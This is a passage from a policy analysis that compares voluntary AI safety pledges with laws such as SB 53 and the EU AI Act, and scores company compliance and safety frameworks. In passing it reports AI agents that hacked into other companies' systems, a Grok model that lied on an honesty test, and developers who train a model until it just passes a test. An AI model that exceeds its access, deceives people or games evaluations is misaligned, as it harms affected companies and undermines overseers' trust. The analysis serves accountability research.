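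The August 2026 testing framework followed Trump's June order by about two months. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot time the remaining steps. The order itself had a slow start. In May, Semafor reported that the White House had paused a planned order on AI oversight after industry figures lobbied against it.

### The timetables of three laws

Convenings can be compared with three laws, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three put duties on developers of the most capable models, though the AI Act also covers many other uses of AI. The table gives the time from each law's formal proposal to its final approval or the governor's signature.

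| Text | Clock starts | Agreed or adopted | Time to text | First date on which a company owes something | Time from text to that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | 4 May 2023 | 21 July 2023 | 78 days | None | No date to count to |
| Bletchley Declaration | Early June 2023 | 1 November 2023 | About 5 months | None | No date to count to |
| Seoul commitments | 2 November 2023 at the earliest | 21 May 2024 | 201 days at most | 10 February 2025 | 265 days |
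| August 2026 framework | June 2026 | 4 August 2026 | About 2 months | Unpublished | Unknown |
| 2026 White House accord | 24 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 5 days | 31 December 2026 | 93 days |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 37 months | 2 February 2025 for banned uses, 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | 8 months and 14 months |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 265 days | 1 January 2026 | 94 days |
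| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | About 9 months | 1 January 2027 | About 12 months |

Pledges can be written much faster than laws. The accord took five days, while the AI Act took more than three years. Once the text exists, most of this advantage disappears. California's SB 53 took effect 94 days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and the accord's first deadline falls 93 days after Trump signed it. The Seoul signatories had 265 days to publish a document, the same time SB 53 took from introduction to signature.

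EU ministers gave the AI Act final approval on the day the Seoul commitments came out. Its first bans applied eight days before the Seoul deadline, but they concern uses such as social scoring rather than frontier models. The duties on general-purpose models are the fairer comparison, and they took effect six months after the deadline.

The choice of starting date can make a law, like a pledge, look faster than it was. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Counted from that introduction, California needed almost 20 months. But SB 53 at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the duties on frontier developers only in July 2025. Those duties went from draft to signature in under three months, about as long as the Biden White House spent on its eight promises, though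 much of the preparation had taken place during the long debate over SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul then took six months to sign it while negotiating changes.

### The argument from speed

Supporters of pledges often argue that AI changes faster than legislatures act, while governments can obtain pledges quickly. They conclude that pledges should come first and that laws can follow once legislators know what they need.

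A year after the 2023 commitments, several people told Transformer, which published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the commitments were a good first step. They said the commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, told the Washington AI Network that the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and with governments around the world.

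#### Does AI change faster than legislatures act?

The EU's experience supports this premise. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations because the technology had changed. This is one reason the process took 37 months. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI.

Still, legislatures can act within a year when they want to. Two large states each took a bill from introduction to signature in about nine months. Slow procedure also does not fully explain Congress's inaction, which has political causes too, including Trump's opposition to federal legislation.

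Nine months is a long time in this field, and a law or pledge that names current models or tests would go out of date quickly, as the 2023 pledge's list of frontier models did. Duties to publish a policy or report an incident last longer, whether they are in a law or a pledge. The speed of AI development is therefore a reason to write rules that do not depend on technical details, but it does not help a government decide whether those rules should be voluntary.

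#### Are pledges quick?

Convenings are fast if speed is measured by the time taken to produce a text. But the five-day figure for September 2026 makes the convening look faster than it was, because the convener decides when to call the meeting. The accord responded to AI agents that had already hacked into other companies' systems. On the day of the lunch, as Basu noted, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before those intrusions began. Measured from those warnings, the response was much slower. A law requiring companies to pass on such warnings might have led to an earlier response, though that would depend on staff and managers recognising which warnings mattered.

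Pledges are less impressive when measured by the time to a first due date. Only two of the five convenings in the table have a public deadline for companies. The accord's deadline, at 93 days, comes sooner than the RAISE Act's, at a year, but the items due are preliminary. The roadmap, for instance, will set out how each company means to introduce controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such behaviour prompted the lunch, and three months after the signing the public will have a plan for controlling it.

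#### Should pledges come first?

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require that a quickly agreed text do some good before a law could. Whether an early pledge makes a later law less likely is a separate question.

The benefit of a fast convening is easiest to see in July 2023, when no law specific to frontier models applied in the United States or the EU and none was close. A pledge that covered seven companies immediately was better than nothing. Within days, four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, acting on their promise to set up or join a forum, which was among the easiest to keep. Promises that required more work had no deadlines, so a company could do little for months without clearly being in breach. A year later, Transformer judged adherence "patchy".

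By September 2026 the order had reversed, and laws came before the voluntary accord. When the companies signed it, SB 53 had applied for almost nine months and the EU's duties on general-purpose models for almost fourteen. The accord came before legislation only at the federal level. It could still add something the statutes lack, such as an outside audit of a company's controls, but its supporters cannot defend it as a stopgap in the absence of rules.

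Speed would matter more if a convening could coordinate an emergency response. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that do not, but a president who has all the rivals at one table can ask them to pause together, which no legislature could arrange in a week. Trump did not try to arrange a joint pause. Hours before the lunch he said that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The accord called for controls and audits from the companies, and OpenAI had already halted its rollout without the accord.

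### Flexibility

Defenders of the 2023 commitments told Transformer that they valued flexibility as well as speed, and the accord's first months provide some evidence of that flexibility. The task force asked for incident reports in October and settled the dates in December, without reopening the text or holding a vote. At the December meeting, officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography and repeated the government's assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A regulator under a statute might have lacked the authority to take up a new subject so easily.

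The same freedom makes the dates easy to move. If the task force and the six companies agree in January that the internal standards need until the summer, they can say so in a post on X, where the White House published the current dates. California would need a new bill to postpone SB 53. A deadline puts less pressure on a company that is running late if the company can agree to an extension with the task force, as all six can here.

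Some people who accept the case for starting with pledges think it holds only for a time. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that nobody could rely on voluntary testing "indefinitely" and that external assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary. On this view, flexibility is most useful while nobody knows what a good test looks like, but becomes a weakness once people do know, because a company can use it to avoid the test.

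### Who has a say when the text is quick

Critics of fast convenings reply that haste means fewer people are consulted, and the drafting of the accord supports them. The reports name Zuckerberg, Huang, other executives and administration officials as the people involved before the signing. Trump then said that he would consult industry before choosing someone to oversee the agreement. He did not say until 4 October, after the signing, that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Those groups could still influence how the companies carry out the accord, but they had no chance to ask for a clause on publishing the audits.

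A slower process can allow wider consultation. The Biden White House said that it discussed the 2023 commitments with 20 other governments in the 78 days before announcing them, but members of the public had no formal opportunity to comment. The AI Act went through a public consultation and thousands of proposed amendments in the European Parliament. These steps took up some of its 37 months, so comparing only the time taken ignores the benefits of consultation.

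The White House has also listened to a small circle when no deadline forced it to. In May 2026, it put on hold an order that would have created some oversight for powerful new models, without an official licensing regime. OpenAI supported the order, according to a Semafor source. Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to call it off, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Zuckerberg then drafted the order's voluntary successor in September, an accord that Sacks publicly praised.

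Defenders of the accord could fairly argue that a president facing public alarm cannot hold hearings first, and that a short general text leaves room for others to contribute later. This justifies the five days, but not the lack of public consultation in the 65 days that followed. The administration could have published draft deadlines in October, taken comments for a month and still announced the final ones on 3 December. Instead, officials settled the deadlines in a meeting with the six companies that would be subject to them.

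## The compliance record of the 2023 White House commitments

The White House created no means of checking whether companies kept the promises they made in 2023. Journalists made the first attempts to check in July 2024. The fullest assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions. It found that, by the end of 2024, the average company had published evidence of doing 53% of what it had promised. This figure measures what companies disclosed, which may be more or less than what they did.

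### The first-anniversary reviews

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories how they had carried out each promise, and all but Inflection replied. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Heikkilä found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, insider threats, research on societal risks and watermarking, but less on public reporting and on letting outsiders report flaws. Hindi (2024) noted in *Hickok* that Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer whom Heikkilä quoted, thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI.

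Transformer relied on outside critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had assessed developers for a project called AI Lab Watch, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, paid researchers who reported flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) and cases where a model helped someone do harm. Stein-Perlman thought even a programme with these gaps arguably complied, because the promise was so vague. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through.

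Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. None of the eight commitments set a minimum amount of testing, so the one-week schedule probably did not violate any of them.

By November 2024 the companies were giving a more favourable account, saying they were working to fulfil the commitments, as Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* Critics and companies were each applying their own standard, so they were unlikely to settle the matter until someone decided what would count as keeping each promise.

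### How eight promises became 30 questions

Wang and colleagues split each promise into two to seven indicators and took the wording of each from the White House text. The loosely worded seventh promise, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of its products), advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

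The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 questions, for a total of 480 scores. A company received a 1 on a question if its own public documents showed that it had done what that part of the commitment required, and a 0 otherwise.

The researchers accepted only information a company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, reasoning that companies should control their own scores. After collecting the main documents by hand, they used Perplexity, an AI search service, to search for each company on each question, and read the pages it returned. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

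Two of the four researchers scored every pair independently, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and agreed on a score for each. They wrote more specific criteria as disagreements came up. For the question on trust and safety teams, they decided that a company must name such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to act.

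Wang and colleagues generously call a 75.6% match between two readers "substantial agreement". Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and full agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording and to uneven detail in the companies' documents. If two careful readers of the same documents differed on a quarter of the answers, a company and its critics could easily differ on as many.

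### The scores

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, IBM scored 53.3%, and Nvidia and Salesforce each scored 50%. Six other companies scored between 36% and 47%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

The table gives the points of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, added up from the researchers' answers to each question.

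| Promise | Questions | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Sharing information | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3. Securing model weights | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Marking AI content | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
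| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7. Societal risks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 8. Society's challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** | **24** | **23** | **22** | **20** | **20** | **11** |

The July signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight companies that joined in September 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership earned a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other firms and for belonging to a forum that discusses risks, but that explains little of the 34-percentage-point gap. Inflection, which signed in July but never joined the Forum, scored about the same as the September group.

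The companies scored highest on the promise to mark AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. The researchers gave full marks to eight of the 16 companies because their flagship models produced neither, so the promise did not apply to them. The other eight averaged about 84%, and many of them followed a shared technical standard for recording where a file came from. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so, and scored zero.

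The promise to secure model weights had the lowest average score, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in the summary of the published paper. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three each. Anthropic was the only one to disclose a programme against insider threats. The promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws had the next lowest average, 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero.

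The promise to share information scored about 53%, but results varied widely across its four questions. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the Institute access to their models. Selling services to agencies or testifying before Congress did not count. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk area on the White House's list.

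Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would want customers to know about anyway, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### How OpenAI earned 25 points

OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming because it had published a safety report on its o1 model that described internal tests and covered every risk area on the list, and had recruited a network of outside experts. It earned all four points for sharing information by belonging to the Forum and the consortium and through its agreement with the AI Safety Institute. It also earned both points for its bounty programme, and all four for marking AI content because it had watermarked its audio and images and built a tool to recognise DALL-E 3 images.

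OpenAI scored two out of three on model weight security. It had described a secure research environment and an internal system for controlling access, but the researchers found no evidence of a programme against insider threats. Its total for the first five promises was 15 points out of 16.

The other four lost points came from the last three promises:

- Its report on o1 discussed several safety problems, but the researchers wanted a comprehensive account of the model's limitations.
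- Its usage policies listed what customers must not do, without setting out appropriate uses.
- It had created a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team.
- It had set up a $2 million fund with Microsoft to improve public understanding of AI. The researchers judged that the fund dealt with what AI can do, while the promise also covered its nature, limits and impact.

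Most of these were close calls. Google earned the point for limitations with a short section at the end of its report on Gemini, and a different scorer might have accepted OpenAI's discussion of safety problems. One of OpenAI's points is also in doubt. Transformer had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, yet the researchers credited the company with including them, citing its 2023 announcement of the programme. OpenAI's score could reasonably be a point or two higher or lower, which is enough to change whether it ranks above Anthropic. Apple, with four points, would still be far behind both.

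### How firm is the average?

Wang and colleagues report different figures for the average in different versions of their paper. The conference's web page gives 52%. The published paper gives 54% in its summary and 53.3% in its results, while the longer version they posted online gives 53% in its summary and 52.3% in its results.

They do not explain the differences. They evidently revised some scores without updating every sentence, because the text of the longer version gives Microsoft 83.3%, while its answers for Microsoft add up to 73.3%, the figure in the published paper. The best-supported figure is 53.3% (256 of 480 points), the only one of the five that fits the published averages for Forum members and other companies.

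A similar slip affects the promise on model weights. The researchers decided that Palantir, which sells software built on AI, was not a frontier developer, and gave it all three points by default. With those points, the average for this promise is 22.9%, as in the published results, and ten companies score zero. The summary gives an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero, which would be correct only if Palantir had scored nothing.

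The table shows how much the overall average depends on the method.

| Method | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every question counts equally (as published) | 256 of 480 | 53.3% |
| Leaving out model weights, the weakest promise | 245 of 432 | 56.7% |
| Leaving out the marking of AI content, the strongest promise | 197 of 416 | 47.4% |
| Leaving out full marks for promises that did not apply | 221 of 445 | 49.7% |
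| Every promise counts equally | Not applicable | About 49% |

Weighting the commitments equally lowers the average because public reporting, on which companies scored fairly well, accounts for seven of the 30 questions, while outside reporting of flaws, on which they scored poorly, accounts for only two. The average stays between 47% and 57% however it is calculated, so neither the lowest-scoring commitment nor the choice of weights explains the result.

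The default points also reflect a flaw in the commitments. Companies that train no frontier models signed much the same promises as those that do. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the industry. The White House did this in September 2024, when it obtained pledges against image-based sexual abuse that differed for Meta and Microsoft according to the services they run.

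### When silence counts as failure

A score of zero can mean that the researchers found either no evidence or insufficient evidence. Apple had 26 zeros. The researchers found no relevant evidence for 14 of them, and for most of the others Apple had published something insufficient, such as a description of its red-teaming without the results. Apple had also signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off date.

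Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done, so a company could have fulfilled most of the others privately and still scored badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a company may have good reasons for not disclosing its security measures or the information it shares with governments. They argue that the public may still reasonably expect evidence, because the companies made their promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that a company can raise its score by publishing more. Finally, for each question about securing model weights, at least one company met the criterion, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

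This is a good argument for expecting disclosure, but it does not show that companies that disclosed nothing had done nothing. Their silence is stronger evidence of inaction for some promises than for others.

A company can break the commitment to public reporting simply by not publishing. The July signatories earned 37 of the 49 available points for this commitment, or 76%, which is better than their overall score, but only Anthropic earned all seven of its points. The commitment specifically calls for the results of adversarial tests. Amazon, Google and Meta described such tests on their flagship models without publishing the results, and the researchers found nothing from Inflection. This is the study's clearest evidence of broken promises. However, the researchers scored each company's flagship model, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Amazon's Nova, and the July text's scope clause is ambiguous,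 so a company might argue that the commitment did not cover its model.

A company's silence is also strong evidence that it has no bounty program, because bounties are meant to attract reports from outsiders, and a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts none. Discretion alone is therefore unlikely to explain why eight companies scored zero.

A company's silence is much weaker evidence when the commitment concerns model weights. The researchers found no clear sign that Google had a programme against insider threats covering Gemini, though it would be surprising if a company of its size had none. Heikkilä, who put questions to the companies, had found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats. Neither method included an inspection, so outsiders could not know whether the companies' security was much better than 17% suggests or no better at all.

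The rules on evidence can also make a company's compliance look better than it was. Because the researchers excluded press reports, the account of OpenAI's rushed week of testing could not affect the company's score. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something else that worked against the same promise. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could earn the point for a bounty programme even if the programme excluded the most worrying kinds of flaw, which was Stein-Perlman's complaint.

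Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers credited this as public reporting but required more for information sharing. Salesforce pointed to a bounty programme but had not specified that it covered the company's AI systems.

They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what the company has done on each. Such a page gives critics specific claims to check, though it does not prove compliance.

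### What companies would have done anyway

Even if every score were accurate, the study would show how closely companies' conduct matched their commitments by the end of 2024, but not how much of that conduct the commitments caused.

Some of the credited conduct predates the commitments. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. Two of Meta's 20 points rest on documents from 2022, one about using AI against climate change and the other about a training programme. Commercial motives account for other points, such as the one every company earned for describing a model's capabilities. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, told FedScoop that the pledges were broad and not "game-changing".

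It is also unclear why the early signatories scored higher. They had about two months longer to publish evidence than the September group, but both groups had at least 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The White House began with companies that were already writing safety reports, so their high scores may reflect its selection of companies more than the effect of signing.

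The commitments led to some disclosure. Google published an update on its progress towards them in 2023. Salesforce published one in 2024, reporting better red-teaming and less toxic output from one feature. It is unclear whether Salesforce would have improved its red-teaming without the commitments.

A better test would score each company's conduct before July 2023 on the same 30 questions and compare the two scores. It could also compare signatories with developers that never signed, such as xAI. That comparison would be imperfect, because companies that choose to sign probably differ from those that do not, and FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had ever asked xAI to sign. Still, it would separate existing practices from new ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after signing, partly to make clear whether they have changed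 anything. Companies have an incentive to credit themselves with changes, so these reports would be more useful if companies had also described their practices on the day they signed.

### Since the end of 2024

After Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stand by the voluntary commitments they had made under Biden. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the government. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop published no answer from the other seven. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but no one revoked the companies' commitments.

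Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the change of government to bring less federal pressure on companies and a lower priority for safety. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered. Repeating the 2025 study would help show who was right, but the closest thing from 2026 measures something else.

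*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published for nine companies in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using mainly public information and a survey that only five of the companies completed. As a group, the companies scored lowest on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The eight promises of 2023 barely address that subject, and at least four of the nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) never made them. The grades therefore cannot show whether the original signatories have kept more or fewer of their 2023 promises since Wang and colleagues' count ended.

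## The compliance record of the Seoul commitments

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, and ten of the 16 original signatories have done so. They also made more demanding promises: to include thresholds that someone could test a model against, to follow the framework, and to keep following it when that becomes expensive. Compliance is weaker at each step, and in February 2026 the company with the best-graded framework dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

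### Who published a framework

The evaluation nonprofit METR keeps a count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 20 companies, because four joined after the Seoul summit.

| | Original signatories, May 2024 | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
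| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not write a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on the user's own device.

Few companies that missed the deadline have caught up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 published frameworks in its March edition and still 12 in its December edition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, gave the same total in early 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent check on individual companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still published no framework as of 3 June 2026.

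xAI is the one clear late finisher. In February 2025 it put out a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and it published a fuller version that August, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A generous reader could credit xAI with meeting the deadline, since it did publish something, but a framework full of placeholders told nobody what the company would do about a dangerous model.

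Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit for which Gallagher writes, applied a stricter test. It checked whether each of the 16 original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge and found that ten had not, including Meta, which had a framework. It is therefore accurate to say both that ten companies published frameworks and that ten fell short, since a company can do both.

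Zhipu's silence may have a local explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) cautioned that company self-governance is much less prominent in China, where the state already regulates advanced AI. That is a fair reason not to mark Zhipu down for lacking practices it never claimed to have, but a weaker excuse for not publishing a document it had promised to two foreign governments. The explanation does not apply to Mistral, a French company. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, whereas Meta refused to sign it but updated its framework in April 2026, so a company's signature is a poor guide to what it will publish.

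### What the frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 edition also lists which elements each of the 12 frameworks included. The table shows the elements most relevant to the Seoul commitments.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
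| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |

A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model has it. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. A framework that carries out this promise needs thresholds, conditions for halting development and conditions for halting deployment. At the end of 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks with all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count does not consider whether the conditions were strict.

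METR recorded whether an element was present but did not grade it. The Midas Project graded the original signatories in February 2025. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project credited several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers, but it found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company.

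The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached a similar view in 2026. They graded nine companies' frameworks on four criteria that SaferAI, another nonprofit, had developed:

- Risk identification: does the company look for known dangers and for new ones?
- Risk analysis and evaluation: has it turned the risk it will accept into thresholds that it can measure?
- Risk treatment: does it have safeguards, and does it monitor whether they work?
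- Risk governance: who is responsible, who checks them, and what does the company disclose?

SaferAI supplied evidence, but the institute's own panel assigned the grades, without fixed weights for the criteria. The next table lists the grades of the five companies with frameworks and the level of harm each company names.

| Company | Grade | Harm the company describes | A main complaint from reviewers |
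|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | More than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, in its legal compliance document. Its main policy is about threats on the scale of human survival | It has retreated from its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Leaders can override the internal safety advisory group |
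| Google DeepMind | C | "Severe harm", without a figure | Nobody outside can tell who has the power to stop a release |
| Meta | C- | Catastrophic outcomes, described for each type of risk | The board has no stated power over deployment |
| xAI | D | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | No one has defined authority to act when a model crosses a threshold |

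The four companies without frameworks did worse. Alibaba and Zhipu received a D- rather than a failing grade, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments.

Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its panellists, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, share its worries. Such a panel may give every company lower grades, but its views are less likely to explain the companies' ranking, since the Midas Project had also put Anthropic first. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. That might justify grading Mistral's products differently, but Mistral could have explained the same approach in a framework.

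The figures for harm make the frameworks look more precise than they are. They describe what a company hopes to prevent but provide no test of whether a particular model could cause it. The thresholds that do apply to models mostly rely on qualitative terms. OpenAI's concerns a model that gives novices "meaningful" help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's concerns a model that can "significantly" help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

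The most direct way to apply a threshold based on how much a model helps people is a human uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a relevant task with the model, others attempt it without, and researchers compare the results. Anthropic ran such trials on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model it examined in 2026. Companies that use these thresholds had therefore judged their best models by less direct evidence, such as the models' answers to test questions. Careful assessors could easily disagree about such thresholds, although the Seoul text calls for thresholds whose breach can be assessed.

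### Whether companies follow their frameworks

The Future of Life Institute also recorded how far companies had put their frameworks into practice. By June 2026, two years after Seoul and 16 months after the deadline, it listed Anthropic and Meta as having most of the measures in operation, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs. The assessment relies largely on the companies' own reports.

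Gallagher describes three disputes from 2025 and 2026 in which a company released a model and critics argued that the company's own framework did not permit the release. The account comes from an organisation that campaigns on the issue, but it includes the companies' replies.

xAI's is the simplest. Its August 2025 framework contained a rare numerical limit. If a model lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, xAI would not deploy it. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. If the framework made no exception for coding models, xAI broke it within a week. A company that wants an exception can write one before the release, when nobody yet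 knows which model will need it.

A later xAI release, Grok 4.1 Thinking, shows a different weakness of numerical limits. It complied by scoring 49% on the same test, but a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time. A developer that knows the test can also train a model until it just passes. These problems are an argument for the more flexible thresholds that reviewers dislike, but flexible thresholds make a breach like xAI's almost impossible to prove, as OpenAI's case illustrates.

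In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics argued that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the company's Preparedness Framework. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, each concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

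Even if OpenAI read its own rule correctly, that reading makes a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to measure. A model might therefore have this ability without triggering the safeguard.

On 12 February 2026, Google shipped an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

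A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that the public had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. This is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. Google may have kept its promise, since it had committed to carrying out evaluations and says it did. The evidence shows that outsiders could not check this for a week, which is a lesser failing than releasing an untested model.

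None of the three companies admitted a breach. xAI and OpenAI each replied that the rule did not cover the model in question, and Google replied that it had done the tests. Each company had written its own framework and wanted to release its model, and its own employees decided what the framework meant.

The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment. OpenAI indicated to the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If use by a company's own staff counts as deployment, that testing was completed too late. If it does not, a company can use a dangerous model widely internally, including to build its next model, before any outsider has examined it.

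### Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause

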